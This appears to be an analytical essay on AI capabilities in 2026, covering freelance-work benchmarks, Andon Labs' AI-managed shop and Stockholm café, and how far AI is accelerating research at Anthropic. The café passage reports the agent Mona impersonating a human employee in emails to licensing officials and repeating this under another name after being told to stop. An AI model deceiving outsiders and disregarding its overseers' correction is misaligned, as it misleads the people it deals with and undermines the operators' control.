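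Whether trying the AI first saves money depends on the price of an attempt. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the successes were of average value, an attempt would save about $100 in freelancers' fees at July's success rate of 15.8%, and about $260 at November's 41.3%. If each attempt used the full $150, trying the AI first would have lost money in July and saved money in November.

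The Center for AI Safety found that an AI model couldn't reliably check the work in place of a human. It built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models' projects matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it passed were unacceptable. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a researcher choose a model, but a client couldn't rely on it to decide whether to pay for a particular animation. A firm that replaced its reviewer with such a judge would deliver a lot of bad work.

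### A shop and a café with an AI manager

Running a shop is ongoing work, unlike a freelance project, and earlier orders affect what the shop can sell later. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, began with a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. The shop lost money in the first trial, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. In a second phase, newer models and stricter procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, mostly ended the losses. Because the model and the procedures changed together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

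Andon Labs then moved to full-size businesses. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, deliveries and customer messages (Fortune, 2026). At Andon Market in San Francisco, the agent, Luna, advertised jobs, read applications, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Andon Labs itself employs the workers, so a bad decision by the agent doesn't put their livelihoods at risk.

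In April 2026 the company opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that sales had passed $5,700 by May. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026), a coffee-trade article, reports that less than $5,000 remained of the $21,000 starting budget. Most of the money had gone on one-off setup costs, which a human owner would also have faced, so a few weeks of accounts can't show whether Mona is a worse manager than a person.

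Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The café also got 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

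Some of these errors look easy to prevent without a better model. A list of the kitchen's equipment in Mona's instructions might have stopped the order for eggs, and a spending rule could limit the number of napkins. The mistake with the tomatoes is harder to prevent, because a new human manager would already know that canned tomatoes don't belong in a fresh sandwich, so nobody would think to write a rule about it.

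Mona also posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to alcohol licensing officials, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but Mona did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The instruction may have dropped out of Mona's context, or Mona may have taken it to cover only the first name. Engineers could prevent this deception by locking the signature on its emails, but a firm can't foresee every deception.

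The company describes the business as having no human decision-makers. But the baristas told Mona about the stove and the oven, so they were checking its work even though that wasn't their job. An agent managing a warehouse with no staff might have had nobody to tell it about such problems.

### Clean work and messy work

Wiblin reviewed the evidence of faster AI progress in July 2026, including the mathematical results and the growth in Anthropic's revenue, and found it less decisive than it looked. His main reservation was that models still struggled with complicated real-world work. He thought the best attempts to measure this weakness were still rather odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" in which agents organise live events, and Andon Labs' shop and café.

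Since his review, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 15.8% to 41.3%. This is strong evidence of progress on clean work, where somebody has already written the brief and collected the files, but weaker evidence about messy work such as running a café. Progress on messy work is much harder to track because researchers can rerun a benchmark with every new model, but they can't reopen the same café in the same week with another manager.

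*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes an attempt to use the newest model for more than well-defined tasks. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To prepare the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. It also wrote a marketing plan and proposed prices.

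Nobody had briefed the model on parks or water projects, so it had to learn about the subject on its own, which GDPval tasks don't require. But most of the difficulty of running a business comes later, when customers complain, cancel or don't reply. Mollick wrote around the time of the model's release, too early to know whether anybody would subscribe. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says this definition leaves out most actual jobs.

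Hong's trial is closer to a real job, because a freelancer's client judges one finished product, while an employer also expects an employee to know its standards and earlier decisions. No model in the trial met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the institute's own index of AI capabilities. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all separate a task from the policies and strategy of the business around it. They expect that even models with perfect scores would mainly change how people do their jobs, with workers spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

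### What a better harness has added

Even without better models, engineers could improve the software around the existing ones, and they have tried this on both benchmarks. GPT-5 used to leave black squares in more than half the PDFs it made for GDPval. OpenAI instructed it to convert its files into images and look at them before submitting, gave it limited web access, and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. GPT-5 then looked at its own work in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The share of its work that experts preferred rose by five percentage points.

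Better harnesses seem to have helped even less on the freelance projects at first. When Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5, it finished 1.7% of projects with a harness that let it type commands and 0.8% with one that let it use a mouse and ordinary programs, a difference of two projects. The early trials also allowed only an hour per project and lacked much of the software that agents needed. After the researchers extended the time and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still finished only about 4%.

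By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when necessary and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved results, but doesn't say by how much. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* still listed the older models at their original scores that month, so part of the apparent progress between October and July may have come from this setup rather than from better models.

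On the freelance projects, differences between models have been much larger than any measured gain from a harness. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 41.3%. Harnesses made more difference on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where a better one added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. In those games an agent can tell when it has won, whereas an agent drawing a house for a freelance project often can't tell that the drawing is wrong.

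The effect of a freeze in AI progress therefore depends heavily on its date. If progress had stopped in October 2025, firms would have had agents that failed almost every freelance project, and later evidence suggests that a better harness would have helped them finish only a few more. If it stopped in November 2026, firms would have a model that finishes about two in five. Managers could also make some of their messy work resemble the benchmark projects by writing full briefs and collecting the right files.

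That preparation takes time too. Suppose the expert in OpenAI's calculation needed an extra hour to write down what she would normally keep in her head. With a model that succeeded 74% of the time, her speed-up would fall from about 1.85 times to 1.45 times. A firm whose experts could do all their work this way would still gain far more than firms have gained from most new technologies, but it would need to keep the experts.

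## Research inside the AI companies

The companies that build the models are better placed than other firms to benefit from using them. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can use a new model before it goes on sale and know how it behaves better than most customers do, and their employers gain directly when it does more of the work. If the models can't do some part of the job even there, slow adoption is an unlikely reason. The work also suits AI unusually well, since much of it consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results.

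### How much of the work Claude does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be slightly low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's lines and other software automatically generated some of the rest.

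The share counts all the code Claude typed, though, whether an engineer told it exactly what to write or only named the goal. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them.

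In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to what most people mean by doing research. It estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising that work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. It also claimed that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. AI judges can be far too generous, as was the one the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects. A consistently generous judge could not by itself produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the increase is more believable than the percentages themselves.

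OpenAI said the same month that its agents, under human direction, could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A researcher can supervise several agents at once, but she can't leave them to work alone all day.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came days after the company filed to sell shares to the public.

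### Whether progress has doubled

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in its models' rate of improvement as a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. The doubling is measured against the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much.

Anthropic acknowledged in a public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A month later, in the system card (the technical document released with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, it again reported no sustained doubling due to AI. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

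The August report also had a private version, with a central estimate just below two. METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines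 a model's results on many tests into one score. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An index that had been gaining 10 points a year would now be gaining 19. The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis, and other choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The estimate also relies on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

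METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Progress could therefore have roughly doubled, as METR says, even if Anthropic is right that AI had not yet doubled its progress.

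Outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Most of the team, but not all, concluded that progress had about doubled.

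Some forecasters have extrapolated from the study, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

### Hanson's other explanations

On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson questions the result and lists other explanations that people have offered. One is that progress jumped once and will not keep its new pace. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case progress could slow once computing power returned to its trend. Mowshowitz replies that this was a reasonable reading of the public models but that the unreleased ones rule it out. The unreleased models do weaken this explanation considerably, but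 they cover only a few months.

Hanson also says that the benchmarks may be saturating and that companies may be optimising for the measure. Anthropic's models now get nearly full marks on many of its tests, so few questions remain that can distinguish a good model from a better one. METR accepts that the index may exaggerate general progress because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, but adds that the index has sometimes understated real-world gains.

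Anthropic may also have moved more of its training compute into reinforcement learning, which works best on the kind of task that the index contains. METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster doesn't rule this out, because a company can divide the same total differently. METR saw figures for the separate kinds of training, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether those figures rule it out.

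Finally, Hanson suggests that the doubling may even be a sign of diminishing returns. If Anthropic's researchers now get several times as much done but the models improve only twice as fast, the same amount of work produces less progress than it used to.

### Why 52 times becomes two

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

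The figure of 52 measures the code's speed, which depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contained. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training, and its engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains Claude. Optimising code is also only one part of research, so automating it completely would save researchers only the time they spend on it.

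Better models depend on computing power as well as researchers' labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, separates two sources of progress: more training compute, and better methods that get more out of the same compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of the labour. Tripling that rate would take nine times as much labour.

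| Speed-up of all researchers' work | Speed-up of methods | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 52 times | 7.2 times | 4.1 times |

On these assumptions, progress would speed up only about fourfold even if AI made everything a researcher does, including thinking and talking to colleagues, 52 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks sustaining a doubling now takes perhaps a tenfold speed-up, though she calls this very uncertain.

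Her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls, users of the newest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This gives her estimate little support, because METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

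Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter test for such claims. Under this test, AI provides a fourfold speed-up only if Anthropic would do just as well without any AI but with every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings. In April, the author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

### What people still did

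Anthropic's researchers still chose the problems, decided which results to trust and recognised when an approach had reached a dead end. In one of the company's experiments, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

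Anthropic also ran a smaller test of judgment, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't know in advance whether they are about to choose well, so they still have to weigh a model's advice against their own judgment.

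Staff interviewed by METR similarly said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck, as it has at ordinary software companies, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. These limits are organisational, and they arose even though Anthropic has almost every reason to remove them.

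### Better models or more use of the same ones

Anthropic's repeated tests isolate the effect of the models fairly well. The training code, the checks and the 129 research moments stayed the same while the models changed, so staff learning to use AI can't explain the rises from 3 to 52 and from 51% to 64%. METR's pilot, in which newer models made people 1.8 times as fast, also isolated the effect of the models fairly well.

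Staff reports support this. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the median researcher in February reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6. In a March poll, the reported gain from Mythos Preview was about four times. By October, it was about 12 times with the newest internal model, double the figure staff reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The absolute numbers are probably too high, but improved skill with AI is unlikely to explain a doubling between February and March.

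Some of the gain came from the software and procedures around the models. The amount of code each engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. This required both capable models and tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change, and calculates that doing so earlier would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Other firms could set up similar reviews without waiting for a new model.

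Anthropic also asked 18 of its researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Most of the researchers, who had used Mythos Preview and could have built the software themselves, did not expect better integration to be enough for it to replace a junior colleague. Anthropic suspected that fewer researchers would have answered favourably after further discussion.

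A freeze would therefore have prevented much of the gain Anthropic's staff reported during 2026. It would also have removed the purpose of much of the research, which is to make better models. Other firms would start further behind, because they can't buy the internal models that produced the largest reported gains.

Anthropic expects major changes even if progress stopped at the level of mid-2026, which it considers unlikely, because a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. It gives no measurements to support that ratio. Its best example is Project Glasswing, in which Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks. The people responsible for that software couldn't fix the flaws fast enough to keep up.
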